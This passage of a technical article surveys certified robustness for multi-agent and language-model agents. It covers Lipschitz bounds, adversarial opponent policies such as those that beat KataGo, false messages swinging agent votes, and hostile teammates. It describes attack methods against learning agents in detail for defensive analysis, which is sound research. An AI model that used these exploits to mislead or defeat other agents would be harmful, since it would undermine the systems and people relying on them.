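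Even a corrected theorem would not cover opponents if it still assumed a shared reward. The definition of He and colleagues allows each agent its own reward, but their existence proof assumes that all agents share one. Han and colleagues explain, for their own concept, that if each adversary tries to hurt one particular agent and the agents are rivals, the adversaries are rivals too. There may then be no single worst attack, so the worst-case value is not well defined.

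This problem does not arise in a zero-sum game where only one player receives false observations. The opponent and the adversary both want to lower that player's reward, so they can be treated as a single adversary. The continuity argument of Han and colleagues then shows that a robust policy exists for that player.

Both groups also trained agents for competitive games, with some success. In keep-away, one agent tries to reach a landmark while an opponent pushes it away. Under learned attacks that could change each observed number by up to 1.0, Han and colleagues' method averaged −9.64, compared with −14.72 for MADDPG and −13.51 for M3DDPG. In a game where two agents must hide their true target from an opponent, it scored 1.23, while both baselines scored below zero. These results are against particular attackers, and neither group reports training a new opponent to exploit the finished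 policies.

### Opponents who change the true state

An opponent can change what the player correctly observes by moving, without falsifying anything. Its moves can create situations far from any that the player met in training.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this on simulated robots that had learned to compete by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues trained another blocker specifically against this runner, for less than 3% of the time steps used to train the runner, and it won 86%. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over or failed to reach the finish line.

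They replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position to check whether the blocker was winning by influencing what the runner observed. The "blind" runner won 99% of games against the same blocker, but it did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%.

Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games. The runner could therefore cope with many unfamiliar sights, so the strange posture alone does not explain the result. A runner trained against the new blocker learned to beat it, but repeating the search produced a second blocker that could beat the retrained runner. The second blocker relied more on physical contact, which suggests that the original weakness had become harder to exploit.

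In these games, the runner receives an accurate report of where the blocker is, so the observation perturbation is zero. The certificate compares the runner's actions under a true and a false report of the same state, whereas the blocker changes the state itself.

A Lipschitz bound also limits how differently the runner acts towards a standing blocker and a fallen one, but the limit is weak because the two observations are far apart. Suppose 25 of the observed numbers each change by 0.2, an ℓ2 distance of 1. For a softmax policy with L = 3, even the sharper tanh bound then allows a total variation of 0.79. The runner may also need to respond differently to a fallen blocker than to a standing one.

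The blind runner is an extreme case of a smooth policy, since its Lipschitz constant with respect to the blocker's position is 0. That made it almost unbeatable for one opponent but easier to beat for another. A policy with a moderate limit on its response to the opponent's position and a looser limit on its response to the robot's own joints might be a better compromise, but Gleave and colleagues did not test one.

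### Strong Go programs with weak spots

Strong play does not remove this weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These opponents won more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman strength. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders that a good human player would avoid, and did not play Go well themselves. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

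KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these games to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games began from such positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. A newly trained opponent beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games by exploiting a weakness the developers had not targeted. KataGo examined 512 positions per move in that test, and the new strategy became less effective when KataGo searched much further. Another new opponent beat a stronger network from May 2024.

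An observation certificate would give KataGo almost no protection against an opponent. KataGo receives the exact board, and any two different boards differ at one or more intersections. If the network encodes a stone as 1 and an empty intersection as 0, a certificate for changes below 1 in the ℓ∞ norm covers no legal board other than the original. KataGo also chooses its moves by searching ahead, so a Lipschitz bound on its network would not directly limit how its moves change.

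A certificate limits how much false observations can add to a player's exploitability, but it does not limit the exploitability the player already had. The runner's worst-case chance of winning was at most 14% with accurate observations, and KataGo's was below 3% in the 2022 tests. These chances are already so low that proving false observations cannot reduce them much is not very reassuring.

### Certificates for competitive play

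No published method appears to compute a Lipschitz certificate for a policy that must withstand arbitrary opponents. The predator-prey and tag experiments of Bukharin and colleagues use a smoothness penalty, which gives no guarantee about the trained policy. The certified results for the video game Pong come closest, but they cover only one opponent, the game's built-in paddle. A different opponent could lead the player to states where its certified radius is smaller, and could change the winning probability on which the reward certificate is based.

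Some certified work also addresses a related problem, uncertainty about other agents' policies. ROMAX, a 2021 method by Chuangchuang Sun and colleagues, uses convex relaxation to bound a network's outputs. He and colleagues cite it among studies of this uncertainty, but note that the policies in these studies rely on accurate information about the state.

Most of the pieces for a competitive certificate already exist. A designer could build the player's network from Sandwich layers, convert its Lipschitz bound into a limit on the change in the action distribution, and apply the bound for a whole run. In the running example, this would prove that the player would lose at most 12 percentage points to false observations in a game of five decisions, against any opponent. In a small game, the designer could also compute the best reply to the player's policy exactly. If the policy's exploitability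 were 4 points with accurate observations, the total under attack would be at most 16 points.

Smoothing a policy with random noise also gives a certificate for total reward. It holds in any environment, and so against any fixed opponent. If the noisy policy wins at least 60% of games against every opponent, and the attacker's budget for the whole game is half the noise level σ, the policy still wins at least 40% under attack. But playing 10,000 games against one opponent establishes the 60% figure only for that opponent.

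Large games lack a proved upper bound on exploitability when observations are accurate. Training an opponent gives only a lower bound, because a better opponent may exist. The Go results show that a policy can be exploitable even when no winning strategy against it is known.

A more modest first step would be to test whether policies with built-in Lipschitz bounds resist trained opponents better than ordinary ones. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a suitable environment, in which a robot and a simulated human move boxes on opposite sides of a road that neither can cross. The human can affect the robot only through the robot's observations, so any loss of reward must come from how the robot responds to them.

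## Where do the guarantees fail?

A certificate is useful only if the network has a reasonably small Lipschitz bound, the observation error is small in the chosen norm, and a smooth policy can still perform the task. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary teams of agents.

### Attention layers

Many recent agents use transformers, networks built around attention layers. An attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of them all. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

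Suppose each token is a single number, with x for a robot's own token and s and −s for its two teammates' tokens. The robot weights the three tokens in proportion to exp(x²), exp(xs) and exp(−xs) and outputs their weighted average. At x = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope of the output with respect to x at that point is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 10, moving x from 0 to 0.05 moves the output from 0 to about 3.2. Since s can be as large as we like, no finite number bounds the slope everywhere.

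Real sensors have a limited range, so their readings are bounded. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, though the constant depends on the range. They also propose a version of attention that replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance. This version has a global Lipschitz bound, but the bound grows with the number of tokens. With the same weights, going from 10 tokens to 100 raises their ℓ2 bound nearly sevenfold.

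That growth matters for teams because a policy may treat each agent as a token. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a policy. The agents still draw their actions separately, but attention makes each agent's action probabilities depend on everyone's observations, so one false reading can change the probabilities for the whole team. If it moves the logits of ten agents by up to 0.15 each, the joint total variation bound is 0.17, compared with 0.053 if it affects only one agent.

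Forcing a transformer to have a small Lipschitz bound has so far substantially reduced its accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 145 million parameters to predict text. With a bound below 10, the largest model reached 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which would make any practical certificate vacuous. The network was far better behaved than this bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

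Local bounds are more promising. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), attention has a finite Lipschitz constant within any ball of inputs, and several papers give explicit formulas for it. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter local bound that depends on how a token spreads its attention. In the example above, the slope is steep because the robot divides its attention equally between two very different teammates. If nearly all the weight were on one token, a small change in x would hardly move the average. The paper also turns its bound into a training penalty, but training with the penalty does not by itself certify the finished network.

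### False readings that stay in memory

A policy with memory updates an internal vector at every step, using the old memory and the new observation. Suppose that a change in the old memory grows by a factor of at most λ during the update, and that a change in the observation grows by a factor of at most β. If the attacker perturbs every observation by up to ε, the error e in the memory satisfies

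eₜ ≤ λ × eₜ₋₁ + β × ε

Starting from an error of 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

eₜ ≤ βε × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹)

For λ below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), so the error stays below βε/(1 − λ). At λ = 1 the bound grows in proportion to time, and above 1 it grows exponentially. The table shows the bound for βε = 0.05.

| λ | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Eventual limit |
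|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 6,890 | none |

If the rest of the network maps memory to logits with a Lipschitz bound of 3, the first false reading can cause a total variation of up to 0.053, as in the running example. With λ = 0.9, this limit eventually rises to 0.53 if the false readings continue.

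Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if λ is below 1. For a simple network that multiplies its memory by a matrix W, adds the weighted observation and applies tanh, keeping the spectral norm of W below 1 is sufficient. The designer can do this by capping W's singular values after every training update. Keeping the memory within a fixed range does not guarantee stability. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a network with S-shaped activations can still be chaotic inside that range, so that two nearly identical memories rapidly move apart.

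Stability limits long-term memory, because the influence of true readings fades as fast as that of false ones. With λ = 0.9, β = 1 and observations of length at most 1, all observations from more than 66 steps ago together change the memory by at most 0.01. A robot that receives its destination only at the start of a long trip could therefore lose that information. In Miller and Hardt's tests, the effect on performance varied with the task. Stability made no difference for simple recurrent networks that modelled music or labelled travel queries. But for LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, it raised perplexity on a language task from 95.7 to 113.2 (lower is better).

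In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) build recurrent networks that are stable for every setting of their trainable weights. The design can also guarantee that, over any run, the sum of squared output changes is at most γ² times the sum of squared input changes. This bound can be used in the KL argument for whole runs, because a softmax policy's KL divergence at each step is at most a quarter of the squared logit change. With γ = 3 and ε = 0.05, the total variation over t steps is at most 0.053√t, the same as for a policy without memory and with L = 3. The guarantee for a single decision is weaker, because the effects of earlier perturbations could all appear at once.

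A stable network can still be part of an unstable loop. A false reading changes the robot's action, the action changes its true position, and the new position changes the next reading. Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026), in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, study a controller in which a transformer reads recent observations and adjusts a short-range motion planner. Their condition for a stable loop is

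(1 − ρ) × (1 − A) > g

ρ is the fraction of a difference in the robot's motion that remains after one step, A is the corresponding fraction for the transformer's memory, and g measures how strongly the motion and the memory affect each other. If ρ = 0.8 and A = 0.5, g must be below 0.1.

Marino and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots that swapped places under random sensor and motion noise. When training only encouraged the transformer to forget (A below 1), the robots collided in 5 of 15 runs. When it encouraged the full condition, they collided in none of 15, though the true collision rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Training also enforced the condition only through a penalty based on a simplified formula, so a certificate would need a separate check of the finished controller. Even that check would show only that small differences die out, not that the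 robots never collide.

### When one wrong cell is a large change

Ahmed's robots observe 75 zeros and ones, so a sensor that reports an obstacle in an empty cell changes one number by 1, a distance of 1 in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. The certified radii, about 0.14 on average, cover only fractional values that the robot's encoding never produces. They protect against someone who tampers with the numbers on their way to the network, but not against a sensor that gets one cell wrong. The exact board positions in Go had the same problem.

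The margin rule can certify a larger radius when the robot is very confident. With L = 3, it covers a change of 1 if the top action's logit exceeds the runner-up's by more than 4.24, which makes the top action about 70 times as likely as the runner-up.

For observations like these, it is simpler to try every possibility. The robot can run its network on the received observation and on the 75 observations that differ from it in one cell. If the top action is the same each time, no single wrong cell can have changed it. This certificate is exact and needs no Lipschitz bound. Checking up to two wrong cells takes 2,851 runs and up to three takes about 70,000, so the method is practical only for a few errors.

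The program can handle a missing teammate in a similar way. If the sensor might have failed to report one robot, the program can place that robot in each of the 24 other cells of a 5×5 window in turn and check whether the action changes. The check will often fail for good reason, since a robot should behave differently when another one is in front of it.

### Certifying a vote over messages

Replacing a message can also change it by a large amount. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Bomb at (3,-1)" becoming "Gold at (3,-1)". Its method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), limits the number of false messages but not the size of the change.

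In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages, and the attacker can replace up to C of them with anything. C must be less than half of N − 1. During training, the agent acts on its own observations and a random selection of k messages. After deployment, it runs the same policy on every possible selection of k messages and takes the action the policy chooses most often.

With nine agents and k = 2, there are 8 messages and 28 pairs. If two messages are false, 13 pairs contain at least one of them and 15 are clean. An action with at least 14 votes therefore has at least one vote from a clean pair. In general, the winning action needs more votes than there are selections containing a false message. The agent can check this at every step without knowing which messages are false.

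The guarantee does not prevent an attack from changing the action. Suppose 13 of the 15 clean pairs favour waiting and 2 favour going. If the attacker turns all 13 remaining votes to "go", going wins by 15 to 13 and passes the test. To prove that the winner is the same as without an attack, the winning action would need a lead of more than 26 votes in the unattacked vote. With only two actions, all 28 pairs would have to agree.

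The guarantee for total reward has the same weakness. *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, a workshop version by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, states that if the vote passes the test at every step, the attacked agent earns at least as much as in its worst possible run with true messages. That worst run may be extremely rare. Suppose one pair in seven favours a risky move, and ten risky moves in a row cause a collision. An agent acting on random pairs of true messages would collide about once in 280 million attempts, but an attacker who can swing the vote each time could make the collision certain. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the worst reward from training runs, but those would almost certainly miss such a case.

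For continuous actions, AME takes the median of the suggested actions in each coordinate. If more than half the selections are clean, each median lies between the lowest and highest values from clean selections. That range can still include unsafe actions. If some clean selections lead to steering left around an obstacle and others to steering right, the range includes driving straight into it. Sun and colleagues argue that actions in the range are usually safe. For example, if true messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 mph, then 45 should be fine.

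A smaller k exposes fewer selections to false messages but gives the policy less information each time. With nine agents and two false messages, k = 2 is the largest value that works for the median, because at k = 3 only 20 of the 56 selections, fewer than half, are free of false messages.

AME also needs the true messages to overlap in what they report. Suppose only one teammate can see a crate behind a shelf. That teammate's warning appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, so the other 21 can outvote it as they would a single false message, even when every message is true.

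Sun and colleagues tested AME on nine agents collecting food, ten agents managing stock, and nine agents classifying an image together. With one or two false messages, AME's reward stayed close to its reward without an attack. With three false messages, the guarantee no longer applies, but AME still did better than competing methods. Under the strongest learned attacks, teams without AME sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages.

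AME does not protect an agent's own observation, but the two kinds of certificate can be combined. The agent would count only votes in which the top action's lead is large enough to withstand any perturbation within the observation budget. If more than 13 such votes favour one action, at least one clean pair would have chosen it on the true observation too. Sun and colleagues do not test this combination.

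### Text and language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text, which has no natural norm. One substitute is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes LipsLev text classifiers, which have a Lipschitz bound of 1 in this distance. But a few edits can change the meaning of a text. Three replacements turn "Bomb" into "Gold", so an agent whose action never changes within three edits would have to take the same action for both words.

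A more flexible approach replaces the norm ball with a chosen set of changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, define robustness using three numbers. δ is the largest permitted size of a change, measured in any suitable way, and the changes follow a stated probability distribution. A policy is robust if, with probability at least 1 − β, its expected total reward after a random change is no more than ε below the average over all such changes. (Here ε is an amount of reward, not a perturbation budget.)

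Wang and colleagues apply this definition to changes in the model itself, such as pruning or added noise, not to changes in the text it reads. Removing only 20% of one type of internal unit almost destroyed an agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A definition of the same form could cover changes to the text, with δ as the number of altered words and the probability distribution describing how the alterations arise.

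Two features of the definition would need to change first. It compares each result with the average after a change, not with the original performance, so an agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time but never succeeds after any change would count as perfectly robust. Requiring a fixed minimum reward would solve this. The definition also allows a share β of the changes to do any amount of harm, which is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker would look for those changes. Wang and colleagues also define a stricter version that covers every permitted change. It is closer to a certificate but much harder to establish for text.

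The probabilistic version is easy to test. If 59 randomly chosen changes all leave the reward above a fixed minimum, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of such changes would fail to do so. This assumes the tester can measure the expected reward accurately after each change.

### A teammate under hostile control

If an attacker controls a teammate, the other agents may still observe that teammate accurately. An observation certificate then gives no protection, just as it gives none against an opponent's legal moves, because it covers only perturbed observations. The controlled teammate's action distribution can also shift by the maximum distance of 1, which makes the joint bound vacuous.

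*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) considers a team in which one member may be hostile and the others know neither which one nor its goal. The severity of a hostile policy is the damage it does to an ordinary team, divided by the worst damage that the same member could do. Suppose the team normally earns 100 and the member's worst policy reduces this to 20, a damage of 80. A policy that reduces it to 80 does a damage of 20, so its severity is 20/80 = 0.25.

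A team that prepares only for the worst attack may respond badly to a milder one. Kazari and Dán's method, BATPAL, divides hostile policies into K classes by severity and searches for the worst policy in each class. It trains the other agents to act on their beliefs about which member is hostile and how severe the attack is. They report that BATPAL did better than existing methods against a wide range of attacks.

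They also prove a bound on regret, the reward a team loses by not knowing the best response to the hostile policy in advance. For a policy trained against class k of K, the regret is at most k/K of the range between the normal reward and the worst one. With four classes and the rewards above, the bound is 20 for the mildest class and 80 for the most severe.

The ordinary team already satisfies this bound, so the bound doesn't show that the training helps. By definition, a class-k attack lowers the ordinary team's reward by at most k/K of the range, and no response can achieve more than the normal reward. The evidence for BATPAL is therefore experimental. The proof also assumes that the agents can observe the full state and that the defending policy was trained for the right class, whereas a deployed team has to work out the class as it plays.

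### What smoothness costs a team

A smooth policy may itself perform badly, even when its network has a small Lipschitz bound and the false readings are small. For single agents, Barbara and colleagues found that a designer can trade performance against robustness by adjusting the bound. Teams can lose much more performance in this trade, as a simple game shows.

Suppose every agent receives the same signal x, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each must go right if x is positive and left if it is negative, and the team scores only if all of them choose correctly. Each agent's probability of going right rises linearly with slope L, from 0 at x = −1/(2L) to 1 at x = 1/(2L), and is constant outside that range. L is the policy's Lipschitz constant in total variation. No other policy with this constant does better for a single agent, or for a team whose members all use the same policy and choose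 independently.

When x is positive, n independent agents all go right with probability pⁿ. The two sides are symmetrical, so averaging over x gives

failure rate = (1/L) × [1/2 − (1 − 2^−(n+1))/(n + 1)]

| Agents | Failure rate | Failure rate at L = 2 | L needed for 5% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(8L) | 6% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5/(24L) | 10% | 4.2 |
| 10 | about 0.41/L | 20% | 8.2 |

Teams need steeper policies than single agents because one wrong choice is enough to lose. Halfway between x = 0 and the point where the agents become certain, each agent is right 75% of the time, so two agents are both right 56% of the time and ten are all right only 6%. To keep failures at 5%, each member of a team of ten needs a policy more than three times as steep as a single agent's. For a perturbation of 0.05, that raises each agent's total variation bound from 0.125 to 0.41.

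Shared randomness removes the extra failures that come from agents randomizing independently. If all the agents use the same random number between 0 and 1 and go right when it is below p, they always agree, and the failure rate at L = 2 is 6% for any team size. The bounds for independent agents no longer apply, but in this game we can derive one directly. A false reading can change an agent's choice only if the random number is within L × ε of p, which happens with probability at most 2Lε, or 20% for L = 2 and ε = 0.05. This bound holds however many agents the attacker perturbs. The agents must protect the shared number, because an attacker who gives them different numbers can make them choose differently.

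A more precise signal would help too. If x were never between −0.25 and 0.25, agents with L = 2 would never fail. Precision also matters for agents that simply go right whenever their reading is positive. If each agent's sensor has its own random error of up to ±0.25, these agents go right with the same probabilities as the smooth policy with L = 2, so ten of them fail 20% of the time. Reducing the maximum error to ±0.05 cuts the failure rate to 4%.

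With accurate sensors, this all-or-nothing rule never fails without an attack. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can defeat it only when x is within 0.05 of zero, which happens 5% of the time. The smooth team of ten fails 20% of the time without an attack and 25% when the attacker pushes every reading the wrong way. So the all-or-nothing policy is more robust here, even though it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The margin rule suits it better as a certificate, since the certified radius is the distance from x to zero. In a task like this, the designer should make the scores smooth and let the agents take the top-scoring action, without requiring smooth action probabilities.

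### Reading a claimed certificate

These questions help to show what a claimed certificate covers:

- Which policy does it cover? It may be a smoothed version of the deployed one, as in Ahmed's experiment. If the network has memory, the certificate has to include earlier false readings.
- Which norm or set of changes does it use? A realistic error, such as one wrong cell or one replaced message, should fall inside it.
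- How large is the budget, and does it apply to each step or to the whole episode? An average radius does not protect the observations with smaller ones.
- Which agents can the attacker perturb, and can one agent's false reading reach the others through messages or attention?
- How many steps does it cover? A guarantee for one decision can become vacuous over an episode.
- Which quantity does it limit: the action probabilities, the chosen action, the reward or the safety cost? For reward, check whether the comparison is with the average run or the worst one.

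It is also worth checking whether anyone computed the Lipschitz bound for the trained networks or only assumed that one exists, as Zhu and colleagues did.
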